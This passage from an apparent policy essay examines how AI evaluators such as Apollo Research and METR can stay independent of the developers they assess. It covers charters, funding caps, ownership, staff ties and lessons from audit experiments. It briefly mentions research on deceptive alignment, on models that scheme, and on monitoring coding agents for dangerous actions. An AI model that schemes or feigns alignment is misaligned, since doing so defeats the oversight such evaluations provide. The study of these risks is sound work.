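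In January Apollo said it was still working on further governance mechanisms. None of the later posts listed on Apollo Research's *Our blog* up to October 2026 is about them. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) covers new offices, research, products and policy work, but not the board. The staff list in Apollo Research's *About* identifies only Kokotajlo as a board member and doesn't show who holds the other two seats. Apollo may well have written stronger protections into its charter, but it has given outsiders little reason to rely on them.

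Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which predates the conversion, is the closest thing to a published answer on disclosure. Under these norms, every new project starts at the most private level, and making it more open requires justification. This is reasonable for research that could help someone misuse a model, but it is close to the opposite of a publication duty, under which the company would have to justify keeping a finding private.

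### Stronger devices and their costs

*AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, also argues that a PBC charter alone is a weak safeguard. It says two protections work: a veto that the board can't quietly remove, and control by a body that doesn't profit from a sale. It also says no AI laboratory has built both. An investor has little reason to exaggerate the case for restricting investors, so the argument deserves some weight, although it rests on a handful of companies. Founders can create either protection in several ways.

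A nonprofit parent offers the most control. It can appoint the company's directors and replace them if they neglect the mission, and investors can't outvote it. OpenAI has this structure. According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, its nonprofit appoints every member of the company's board, and a safety and security committee can veto the release of a model. The directors must also put the mission above profit when they decide safety and security issues. An evaluator's nonprofit parent could have similar powers over publication. Apollo could have tried this, but it didn't announce that its old nonprofit would keep any control.

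The disadvantage is that investors dislike buying shares in a company they can't control. In April 2025 SoftBank announced a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but made part of it conditional on a restructuring. Legal control can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. An evaluator's parent would face the same difficulty if the staff sided with a popular founder, especially if the staff owned shares.

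Anthropic gives a similar power to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that entitles it to elect a majority of the board. This stops investors from choosing a board that serves only them, but leaves managers to run the company day to day. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. A founder copying the idea should consider carefully how large that majority must be. Such a trust also needs members who understand AI and have no ties to developers, and few people meet both conditions.

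A company can easily create a safeguard and then not use it. Luthien, a small AI safety organisation that is also moving from a nonprofit to a PBC, has a charter that allows an outside "Mission Guardian Entity" to elect one director, an arrangement Luthien compares to Anthropic's trust. But it has deferred the appointment and set no deadline for it. Until then, its protection comes mainly from its two founders, whose shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders can outvote everyone else as long as they together own more than an eighth of the company. This strongly protects the mission from investors, but not from the founders changing their minds.

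A special share with a veto, like the Class M share in the sample publication clause, is cheaper than a parent or a trust, because its holder doesn't run the company or choose its board. Besides protecting that clause, the veto could block the sale of the company and the removal of a mission director. The wording has to be precise, because Delaware courts read such rights narrowly. If the veto covers only amendments to the charter, the company may be able to eliminate the veto through a merger. Lawyers usually close this gap by extending the veto to changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

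The holder of a veto can block a bad decision, but it would need a separate right to sue to make the company do something, such as publish a report. Investors will also pay less for shares if a university or foundation can refuse a profitable sale. The discount is smaller than with a nonprofit parent, since investors still have influence over everything the veto doesn't cover.

Finally, the charter can limit who may own shares. An evaluator could bar AI developers and their subsidiaries, which would stop a developer from buying influence a little at a time. Delaware allows such limits, but a new one doesn't bind shares already issued unless their holders agree. But developers are among the most likely buyers of an evaluator, so excluding them reduces what investors can expect to earn. Indirect ownership is harder to deal with. Many venture funds that invest in AI own stakes in developers,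 and an evaluator that refused all of them might struggle to raise money. It could reasonably accept small indirect stakes as long as it published them.

For most evaluators, the special share looks like the best trade-off, ideally combined with a limit on ownership by developers. A nonprofit parent makes more sense for an organisation that already has one and doesn't need much capital. Mission directors are useful with either, mainly because they can see what the company is doing. But unless someone other than the investors appoints them, they keep their seats only as long as the investors allow.

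### Selling other services to assessed companies

None of these safeguards directly addresses a commercial conflict of interest within the evaluator. An evaluator with investors needs growing revenue, and the companies it assesses are natural customers for its other products. Financial auditors faced this problem long before AI evaluators did.

The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services, such as consulting. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. According to an internal email that a congressional committee later released, they thought Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep the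 client. Soon afterwards Andersen took an in-house accounting expert, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting.

Andersen collapsed in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients. Non-audit services had roughly doubled the fees Andersen stood to lose in a dispute with Enron. The case doesn't prove that consulting fees corrupted the audit, since the $25 million in audit fees was already a good reason to keep Enron happy.

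Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a listed company while auditing it. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and taking over management functions. Firms can still sell tax advice and some other services to an audit client if its audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves in advance. They can also sell consulting to companies they don't audit. The bans are meant to keep auditors from checking their own work or becoming part of the management they are supposed to check.

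Apollo's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write code. A company can use it to set limits for its agents, block dangerous actions as they happen and investigate earlier failures. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that Apollo monitors trillions of tokens a month for growing technology firms and multinational companies. Apollo hasn't said that any developer it assesses is a paying customer, but it hasn't ruled developers out. In January it said it would prioritise companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents for the product.

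If a developer bought Watcher on a large scale, Apollo would be in roughly Andersen's position. It could then lose a software contract as well as an evaluation contract if it gave that developer an unflattering assessment.

Sales to other businesses create a different conflict, which could push Apollo's findings the other way. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the coding agents the company hopes to make safer. The more dangerous businesses think these agents are, the more reason they have to buy a monitoring tool such as Apollo's Watcher. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes tests Apollo ran in 2026 on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tools for monitoring coding agents. Those tools do a similar job to Watcher, so Apollo has a commercial reason to find faults in them. There is no sign that it has exaggerated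 any, and OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix the weaknesses it found.

The product could also make Apollo less dependent on any one developer. An evaluator with thousands of business customers can afford to lose a developer's evaluation contract more easily than a company that sells only evaluations. This holds only if the developers it assesses contribute little of the product's revenue, which Apollo could show by publishing their share.

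Apollo's answer to these concerns is a separate product team, but the separation appears fairly loose. By May 2026 the monitoring team consisted of a research group and a product group that, in Apollo's words, "feed into each other". Apollo Research's job advert *Applied Researcher Monitoring* told applicants they would work closely with the chief executive and with software engineers from the evaluations team. This is probably a good way to build a monitoring tool, because people who know how models misbehave can help detect misbehaviour. But the arrangement does little to stop commercial concerns from reaching the people who write assessments.

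Even a strict separation of staff would leave both teams with the same stockholders and chief executive. A firm can also rebuild the business it separated, as Andersen did. Its large consulting arm became a separate business unit in 1989 and broke away entirely in 2000, later taking the name Accenture. By then Andersen's remaining partners had built a new consulting business, and they continued to sell its services to Enron. Congress banned audit firms from selling certain services to their audit clients, even through a separate team.

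Apollo's published conflict policy comes close to such a rule but doesn't mention software sales. Under the policy, Apollo refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, outside the evaluation contracts themselves, and won't accept payment that depends on a result. Adding a sentence that bars Apollo from selling Watcher to any developer it has assessed in, say, the past two years would deal with the Andersen problem directly. If developers aren't buying Watcher anyway, Apollo would lose almost no revenue.

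Evaluators will find it harder to avoid checking their own work. In its first year, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release and also did consulting work on deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on ways to train models not to scheme. It has continued to assess OpenAI's models since the conversion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. If OpenAI uses a method that Apollo helped develop, a good test result is partly a success for Apollo. Few people know how to do this research, so a complete ban on collaboration might do more harm than good. A more practical rule would require a different evaluator to test any safeguard that the first one helped design.

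Other evaluators have the same problem. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo and three others for a pilot in which outside assessors work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of the three, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will use its own software platform in the pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Helping a developer debug its training is valuable, but it is closer to a service than to an independent assessment.

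### When a developer buys the evaluator

A developer that owns part of an evaluator can influence it without a contract. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, reportedly without voting rights. Scale was by then an authorised evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute. It also ran public leaderboards that ranked Meta's models against competitors', partly using test questions it kept private.

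Nobody has shown that Scale changed a ranking to please Meta, but this is hard to check from outside because the test questions are private. Keeping them private prevents developers from training their models on the answers, but readers have to trust that the questions stay private. That is harder to trust when one developer owns so much of the company. Meta's lack of voting rights helps only a little, because Scale's managers would still know who their largest investor was.

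After the deal, OpenAI and Google, which had bought training data from Scale, reportedly moved quickly to end or reduce their work with it. Developers share secrets with their suppliers and don't want a competitor to see them. An evaluator that tests unreleased models would probably face the same reaction, so its investors have a commercial reason to refuse a similar deal. However, the prospect of losing customers didn't prevent Scale's deal, which was very large.

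A more recent purchase went further, though the company being bought was less clearly an evaluator. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes software for finding security weaknesses in AI systems. More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used its tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses. RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that the tools can also compare leading models, including those from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI would therefore own software used to compare its models with its competitors'.

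Promptfoo's customers have a protection that Scale's readers lacked, because much of Promptfoo's software is open source and OpenAI promised to continue developing it in the open. If OpenAI changed the tests to favor its own models, outsiders could inspect the change and keep using an earlier version. An evaluator can offer some of the same protection by publishing its testing software and methods, even if it must keep some questions secret. But this doesn't help with assessments of unreleased models, because outsiders can't repeat them.

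The price of an evaluator is unlikely to deter a developer from buying it. Investors had valued Promptfoo at about $85.5 million in 2025, a tiny sum for a leading developer. An evaluator's founders could give an outside body a veto over any sale to a developer, but they should also plan for a sale that goes ahead. The evaluator's contracts could require it to return or destroy other developers' confidential material before the new owner gets access. The evaluator could also commit to publishing all finished assessments before the sale closes, so that the buyer doesn't gain control of unpublished findings about itself.

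Neither a veto nor an ownership limit would stop a developer from hiring the people it wants. As part of the Scale deal, Meta also recruited the company's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Most of a small evaluator's value may lie in the knowledge of a dozen researchers, who can leave for a developer without any change in ownership.

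## Limiting financial and personal ties to developers

A developer can influence an evaluator without owning it, by becoming its largest customer or hiring the people who assess the developer's models. Evaluators limit these risks with rules on whose money they accept, what their staff may own, what staff may assess, and what work they may take next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a developer's version of the basic standard, which is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The standard doesn't specify how much money creates dependence, or whether money from a developer's investors counts.

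### Who could pay

Most evaluators combine several sources of income, and each payer can influence something different.

| Payer | What it can influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Which evaluators exist and which dangers they study | A few large donors can leave at once, and some own shares in developers |
| Governments | Priorities, and sometimes publication | Budgets and ministers change |
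| Subscribers | Topics and timing | They pay for information that others don't have |
| Investors | Products, growth and the choice of directors | They want sales, often to developers |
| The assessed developer | The choice of evaluator, the scope and the next contract | It gains from a mild report |
| A pooled industry fund | Who qualifies as an assessor and who gets each job | Developers can threaten to stop contributing |
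| Insurers | Attention to the losses they cover | They have little stake in harm beyond the policy limit |

An evaluator could sell subscriptions to customers who want accurate results, such as banks or companies choosing between models. But if it depends on subscriptions, it has to withhold its findings from non-subscribers, which conflicts with a duty to publish. It could publish its conclusions immediately and sell only the detailed data, though many readers would probably settle for the free conclusions.

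Insurers also have a reason to want frank assessments, because they lose money if they underestimate a developer's risks. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that insurers could charge less to developers that undergo credible assessments. They concede that AI is harder to insure than cars, because its risks are global and systemic, and that the idea needs strong liability laws. Even then, an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care about the catastrophes that worry evaluators most.

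Under the auditee-pays model, a developer chooses and pays its own assessor. The advantages include that the company that creates a risk pays to measure it, and that funding grows with the number of models that need testing. Charities also don't have to subsidise some of the richest companies in the world, as they do when evaluations are free. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, and wants the field to model itself on larger, established industries.

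Selling AI evaluations can be a very good business. LMArena, which ranks models using the preferences of millions of users, launched its first commercial evaluation product in September 2025. By December, its sales to AI developers and other businesses were running at more than $30 million a year. In January, LMArena (2026) announced $150 million of new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and listed OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it publicly ranks, among the developers it works with.

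Even if an evaluator refuses fees that depend on the result, as Apollo does, the main danger is still that a developer won't renew the contract after an unfavourable report. Refusing payment altogether removes only part of the problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported experts' concern about this.

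### An evaluator with one large client

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million a year. It earns $4 million of this from one developer and receives the rest from donors, governments and smaller customers. It spends $7 million on 28 employees, at an average cost of $250,000 each, and $3 million on computing and overheads. It has $2 million in reserve.

The managers who edit the report on the developer know what would happen to the evaluator's finances if that developer left. The evaluator might save $1 million on computing it no longer needed, but it would still be $3 million a year short, which is the cost of 12 of its 28 staff. If it cut nothing, its reserve would run out in six months.

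Suppose that publishing a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 25 percentage points. The expected cost to the evaluator would be $1 million a year (25% of $4 million). If the evaluator softened the report instead, the other payers might find out and leave. A 5% chance of losing them all would have an expected cost of $300,000 a year (5% of $6 million). Softening the report would therefore be the better choice financially.

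A cap on the share of income from any one source changes this. In the table below, the other income stays at $6 million, so the evaluator has to shrink to comply.

| Cap on one source | Most it can earn from the developer | Total budget | How long the reserve lasts if the developer leaves and the evaluator cuts nothing | Expected yearly cost of a harsh report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 million | $10.00 million | 6 months | $1.00 million |
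| 25% | $2.00 million | $8.00 million | 12 months | $0.50 million |
| 15% | $1.06 million | $7.06 million | 23 months | $0.26 million |
| 10% | $0.67 million | $6.67 million | 36 months | $0.17 million |

With a cap of 15%, the harsh report costs the evaluator less than the soft one. The probabilities are invented, so the example doesn't show that 15% is the right cap, but accountants' international ethics code uses the same figure. It requires extra checks and disclosure when a listed audit client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, and generally requires the firm to resign as auditor after five.

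Making softened reports easier to discover also discourages evaluators from writing them. If the other payers had a 20% chance of finding out, softening the report would cost the evaluator an expected $1.2 million, and honest reporting would be more profitable even without a cap. A cap is therefore less necessary for an evaluator that has to publish its results in full than for one that can quietly rewrite them.

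A cap is hardest for new evaluators to meet. To keep the whole $4 million contract under a 15% cap, the evaluator in the example would need a budget of about $26.7 million. A start-up with a single customer can't comply with any cap. A founder could reasonably phase the cap in over three years and publish the actual share in the meantime.

Under a 20% cap on income from any one developer, an evaluator could still earn all its income from the industry it assesses by taking 20% from each of five developers. It therefore needs a second, higher cap on income from all developers together. Both caps should count software sales, payments from subsidiaries, and free computing credits at their list price. For example, if a developer provided $4 million of an evaluator's $10 million income, an additional $2 million in free credits would raise the developer's share of the evaluator's total resources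 from 40% to 50%.

Arthur Andersen would have complied with any cap of this kind. The $52 million Enron paid it in 2000 was well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, but mattered enormously to the Houston partners who handled the account. A large evaluator also has to make sure no team leader's pay or promotion depends on keeping one client. This applies to Accenture, which is so big that Anthropic's payments could hardly become a large share of its income.

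### A pooled industry fund

A pooled fund lets developers pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. When they wrote in July 2025, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. They note that large listed American companies pay roughly this much for a financial audit. Five such contributions would total $50 million to $250 million, enough to support several organisations of METR's size.

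An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for assessors, such as experience and good security, and approve evaluation methods. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. They suggest starting with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, which already has a smaller AI Safety Fund.

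The fund would prevent a developer from replacing its assessor over an unflattering report, so the assessor would have little to gain from pleasing it. But developers could still put pressure on the fund itself by lobbying for entry requirements that exclude a critic, or by threatening to stop contributing. Starting the fund inside an industry body makes both easier. Binding commitments to contribute for several years would help, and a compulsory levy would help more, although that needs a law.

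Some developers rent much of their computing power instead of building data centres, and rent isn't normally capital spending. Under this formula, a company could therefore train very large models and contribute little. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis for contributions.

A pooled fund doesn't give assessors access to models either. A developer could raise security objections to keep out an assessor it disliked, unless the contributing companies also agree to admit any assessor the fund selects.

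### METR's funding rules

METR has the strictest policy on developers' money among the leading evaluators. It refuses money from the companies and donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which covers, for example, a gift that an employee asks a family foundation to make. Developers' staff include many newly rich people who care about AI safety, so the policy excludes some of METR's most likely donors.

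METR's rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. Under those terms, an organisation could get almost half its money from Anthropic's staff and still call itself independent of Anthropic, so the change is a clear improvement. METR's donation page doesn't mention former employees or investors who own part of a developer.

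METR uses the free tokens it gets from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It calls the amounts significant but doesn't say what they are worth. If a developer withdrew the tokens, METR could buy access to released models at the normal price, which donors might cover. Publishing the tokens' value at list price each year would let readers judge how much METR depends on them.

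METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. The office enforces the European Union's AI Act against developers, so the contract gives METR no reason to favor them. However, a developer might worry about showing its secrets to a regulator's contractor.

METR's donors include foundations and individuals, some of whom work at the trading firm Jane Street. Small donors have little influence over METR because gifts through its recommended platform arrive in batches without conditions, as METR's *Why donate?* explains.

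METR handles staff conflicts of interest mainly through judgement and disclosure. It tries to reduce conflicts where it can and promises to disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy. METR records the full details of any conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published this record.

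This test is sensible because it covers ties that no list of rules would anticipate. But METR's own people have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and they may be too used to the ties to find them troubling. METR could ask an outsider, or publish the written details every time.

### The dispute over METR's ties to Anthropic

These rules came under attack in September 2026, days after Amodei proposed METR as a possible embedded evaluator. Bass (2026), a Substack writer, posted on X that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success and was effectively "on Anthropic's payroll". The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos reported on it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which didn't verify the claim.

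Bass argues that METR can't risk doing anything that would lower Anthropic's value because, according to Bass, Good Ventures funds the organisations that fund METR and holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock. Good Ventures is the charitable foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic.

Moskovitz's charity does own Anthropic shares. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Moskovitz responded to criticism by saying that the shares were entirely in their foundation, with "no personal benefit". The stake's value is less certain. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, so Bass's figure is the top of the range. Good Ventures' latest tax return doesn't show the stake's value because it groups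 private investments together without naming Anthropic.

It is much less clear that any of this money reaches METR. METR's published list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which advises Good Ventures on its grants. Open Philanthropy did give about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later separated. But METR's list is incomplete, and it includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, without naming their contributors, so some of Moskovitz's money could reach METR through those funds. The list also gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much METR relies on any donor.

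The claim that financial ties deter METR from criticising Anthropic is an inference. It requires METR's managers to expect that a harsh report would reduce Anthropic's value, that the foundation would then cut its grants, and that METR would lose more from those cuts than from a reputation for softness. Bass also argues that alarming messages about AI help Anthropic by creating hype and encouraging regulation that suits it. On this theory, reassuring and alarming reports would both be evidence of bias, which makes the theory very hard to test.

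METR has a better-documented link to an Anthropic investor, which Bass's post doesn't mention. METR's donor list includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The anonymous essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs that fund and also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This doesn't mean that Tallinn has influenced METR either, but it shows that a ban on money from developers and their employees can let through money from people who own part of a developer.

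Critics have also pointed to personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a METR report disclosing that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force it to withdraw. Accountants generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated, for example. In the passage Gyges quotes, METR doesn't say whether the people with close ties worked on the assessment, which is the main thing readers need to know.

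Another, less direct personal tie involves the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One of its co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The anonymous essay found no evidence that this had affected Open Philanthropy's decisions. It matters for METR only to the extent that Open Philanthropy's money reaches METR.

METR's published policies address the charge of financial ties to developers better than the charge of personal ties. METR says it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Before the dispute, its founder had acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR could also publish the size of each large donation and ask big donors, including those behind pooled funds, to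 declare any stake in a developer.

### What donor money changes

Bak-Coleman also argues, regardless of the details of METR's accounts, that passing investors' money through a nonprofit doesn't remove their influence. If an oil company's investors funded a charity that funded an organisation assessing oil companies, few people would call the assessor independent. The comparison is fair as far as public trust goes, but less fair as a prediction about results, because many donors to AI safety fear the technology and would probably be pleased if an evaluator exposed a danger.

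Donors also have much less control over a particular report than a paying developer does. They don't usually see it before publication, and a multi-year grant without conditions gives them no easy way to punish the evaluator for it. But donors can influence which evaluators exist. If the main donors care most about loss of control over AI, the field will produce many tests of that and perhaps few of fraud or discrimination, even if every evaluator is honest.

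*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that METR's financial independence only shifted its problem from funding to access. This is slightly unfair to METR, because evaluators that take developers' money need access just as much. Donor funding does make an evaluator dependent on its donors, but this is usually a smaller threat to its findings about any one company than dependence on developers' money.

Donor funding works well only if an evaluator has several large donors and could survive losing any one of them. The income cap applies to donors too. An evaluator that gets 60% of its money from one foundation has roughly the same problem as the evaluator with the $4 million client, except that the foundation has less reason to care about a particular result.

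### Shares, relationships and job offers

An evaluator can refuse all of a developer's money and still employ people who would gain from the developer's success. Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it works best when it is specific. "One of the four authors owns Anthropic shares" is much more useful than "some staff have ties to AI companies". But readers can't do much with a disclosure except trust the report less, so serious conflicts need stronger measures.

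Recusal keeps a person with a conflict of interest out of the assessment. Transformer is a publication that covers AI, and its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company, but not its competitors. An evaluator should be more careful about competitors, because only a handful of companies lead the field and someone married to an OpenAI employee could benefit from a harsh report on Anthropic. It is safer to recuse people with large shareholdings or close family ties from assessments of all the leading developers.

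Recusal should also cover editing and approval. A chief executive with a conflict of interest still has plenty of influence over a report they didn't write if they decide when to publish it.

Divestment, or selling the shares, removes the financial interest. Transformer doesn't let its staff own stock in individual companies it covers or shares in AI-focused funds, but it allows broad index funds. Evaluators could adopt nearly the same rule. But former employees of private developers often can't sell right away. Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually have to wait before they can cash out. Until then, an evaluator can recuse the person or have them give the shares away. Handing the shares to a trustee doesn't help much if the trustee can't sell them either, because the owner still knows what the trust holds.

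A rule that deals only with shares may miss a larger incentive, the prospect of a future job with the developer. If a researcher owned $2 million of a developer's stock and a critical report lowered the price by 1%, the researcher would lose $20,000. A job offer from the same developer might be worth an extra $300,000 a year.

Cooling-off periods require a gap between assessing a company and working for it, in either direction. An evaluator can keep new recruits off assessments of their former employers for a year or two. Restricting people who leave is harder because California, where METR and most leading developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining another employer.

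American auditing law avoids this problem by restricting the firm. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on the company's audit within the past year. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule. If a lead assessor joined a developer within a year of assessing it, the evaluator would announce the move, have someone else recheck the work, and leave the developer's next assessment to another organisation. The assessor could still take the job, but by hiring them the developer would lose a familiar evaluator for that assessment.

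Rotation limits ties that develop during the work. Six METR employees now have office space and equipment at Anthropic, and people who share an office for months tend to become friends. American audit firms have to change the lead partner on a listed company's audit every five years. Koivula and Tlaie want to rotate the whole organisation, as Britain requires for listed companies' auditors. This also weakens the incentive to please a developer, because an evaluator that has to leave after two years can't win a third by being lenient. But rotating individuals is more practical for now, because there are so few capable evaluators that regular changes of organisation would be costly. If the organisation does change, the developer shouldn't choose the replacement.

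### Can strict rules leave enough qualified people?

The usual objection to these limits is that nearly everyone who can assess an advanced model has worked for a developer, might want to, or has friends who do. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that METR's team includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR's founder has said it must compete directly with developers for staff because it needs people who follow the latest safety research. Business Standard reported that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. A five-year ban on assessing former employers would probably have kept METR's founder from taking part in its early work on OpenAI's models.

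Other small fields have reached the same compromise. *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the grantmaker Long-Term Future Fund, required few recusals and tried to compensate with generous disclosure. It did require fund members to recuse themselves if they were in a romantic relationship with an applicant or had been in one in the past year.

The objection is a good argument against long bans on past employment, but a much weaker one against limits on shares. Few researchers would turn down a job at an evaluator because they had to sell stock they were free to sell, although some would if the stock was rising quickly. Researchers also don't need to own part of Anthropic to understand its models. An evaluator can therefore be strict about shares, partners and job negotiations, while accepting developers' former employees after a short gap and disclosing close friendships.

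Not everyone on an evaluation team needs to be free of ties to developers. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the four-eyes principle, under which a second person has to approve important decisions. A former OpenAI researcher could design the tests and explain the results, while a colleague with no connection to any developer decided what the report concluded. If the evaluator had no such colleague, it could pay a university statistician or a retired safety inspector to fill that role. That person might struggle to run the tests but could tell whether the conclusions followed from the data.

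## Evidence from other industries on who chooses and pays the assessor

Limits on an evaluator's income, shareholdings and job moves are based on the assumption that assessors go easier on the people who choose and pay them. Nobody has run an experiment on this with AI evaluators, but researchers have studied it in pollution control, local government, credit rating and medicine. The best of these studies compared auditors' reports with factories' actual emissions.

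### False pollution reports in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily have to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they hire and pay the auditor. The rules already included safeguards. For example, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

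The researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half the plants carried on as before. For the other half, the experiment changed four things:

1. A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised.
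3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

To detect false reports, the researchers needed accurate readings from both groups. Towards the end of the second year, they also sent the colleges to a sample of the unreformed plants, without warning the auditors. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points, soon after the auditor's visit. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of a false report. But this variation would make an auditor's reading too high about as often as too low, and these auditors' readings were mostly too low.

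The pattern was clearest for suspended particles, a type of air pollution. Auditors reported that 93% of the unreformed plants were within the legal limit, while the colleges found that 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass but not so low that they would look suspicious.

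Some of the low readings may have been accurate, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their cleaning equipment that day. But plants in the reformed group also knew the date, and their auditors reported many more violations.

Across all pollutants, auditors working under the old rules overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for auditors under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the scheme.

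Auditors reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at the others, but about six months after the last audits, actual pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. Anyone who saw only the audit reports would have thought the reform had increased pollution. Similarly, a more independent AI evaluator could make models look more dangerous when the models haven't changed.

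The evidence that plants polluted less is weaker than the evidence that reports became more accurate. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the estimated reduction shrinks by a third to a half if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, on plants that were only slightly over the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

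### Which change did the work?

The experiment doesn't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every reformed plant got all four. Testing them separately would have required many more plants. The changes also depend on one another. A plant that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, even if a pool pays the fee. An auditor chosen by lottery will still skip measurements if the fee is too low. Without re-checks, a better-paid auditor might keep the extra money and do no better work.

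Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, but something else could have changed at the same time. They also found that auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked became more accurate at unreformed plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too.

The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI covers roughly the first two changes. The Gujarat results don't show that these two changes would have worked without the re-checks, so a fund should set aside money for a second evaluator to repeat part of the work.

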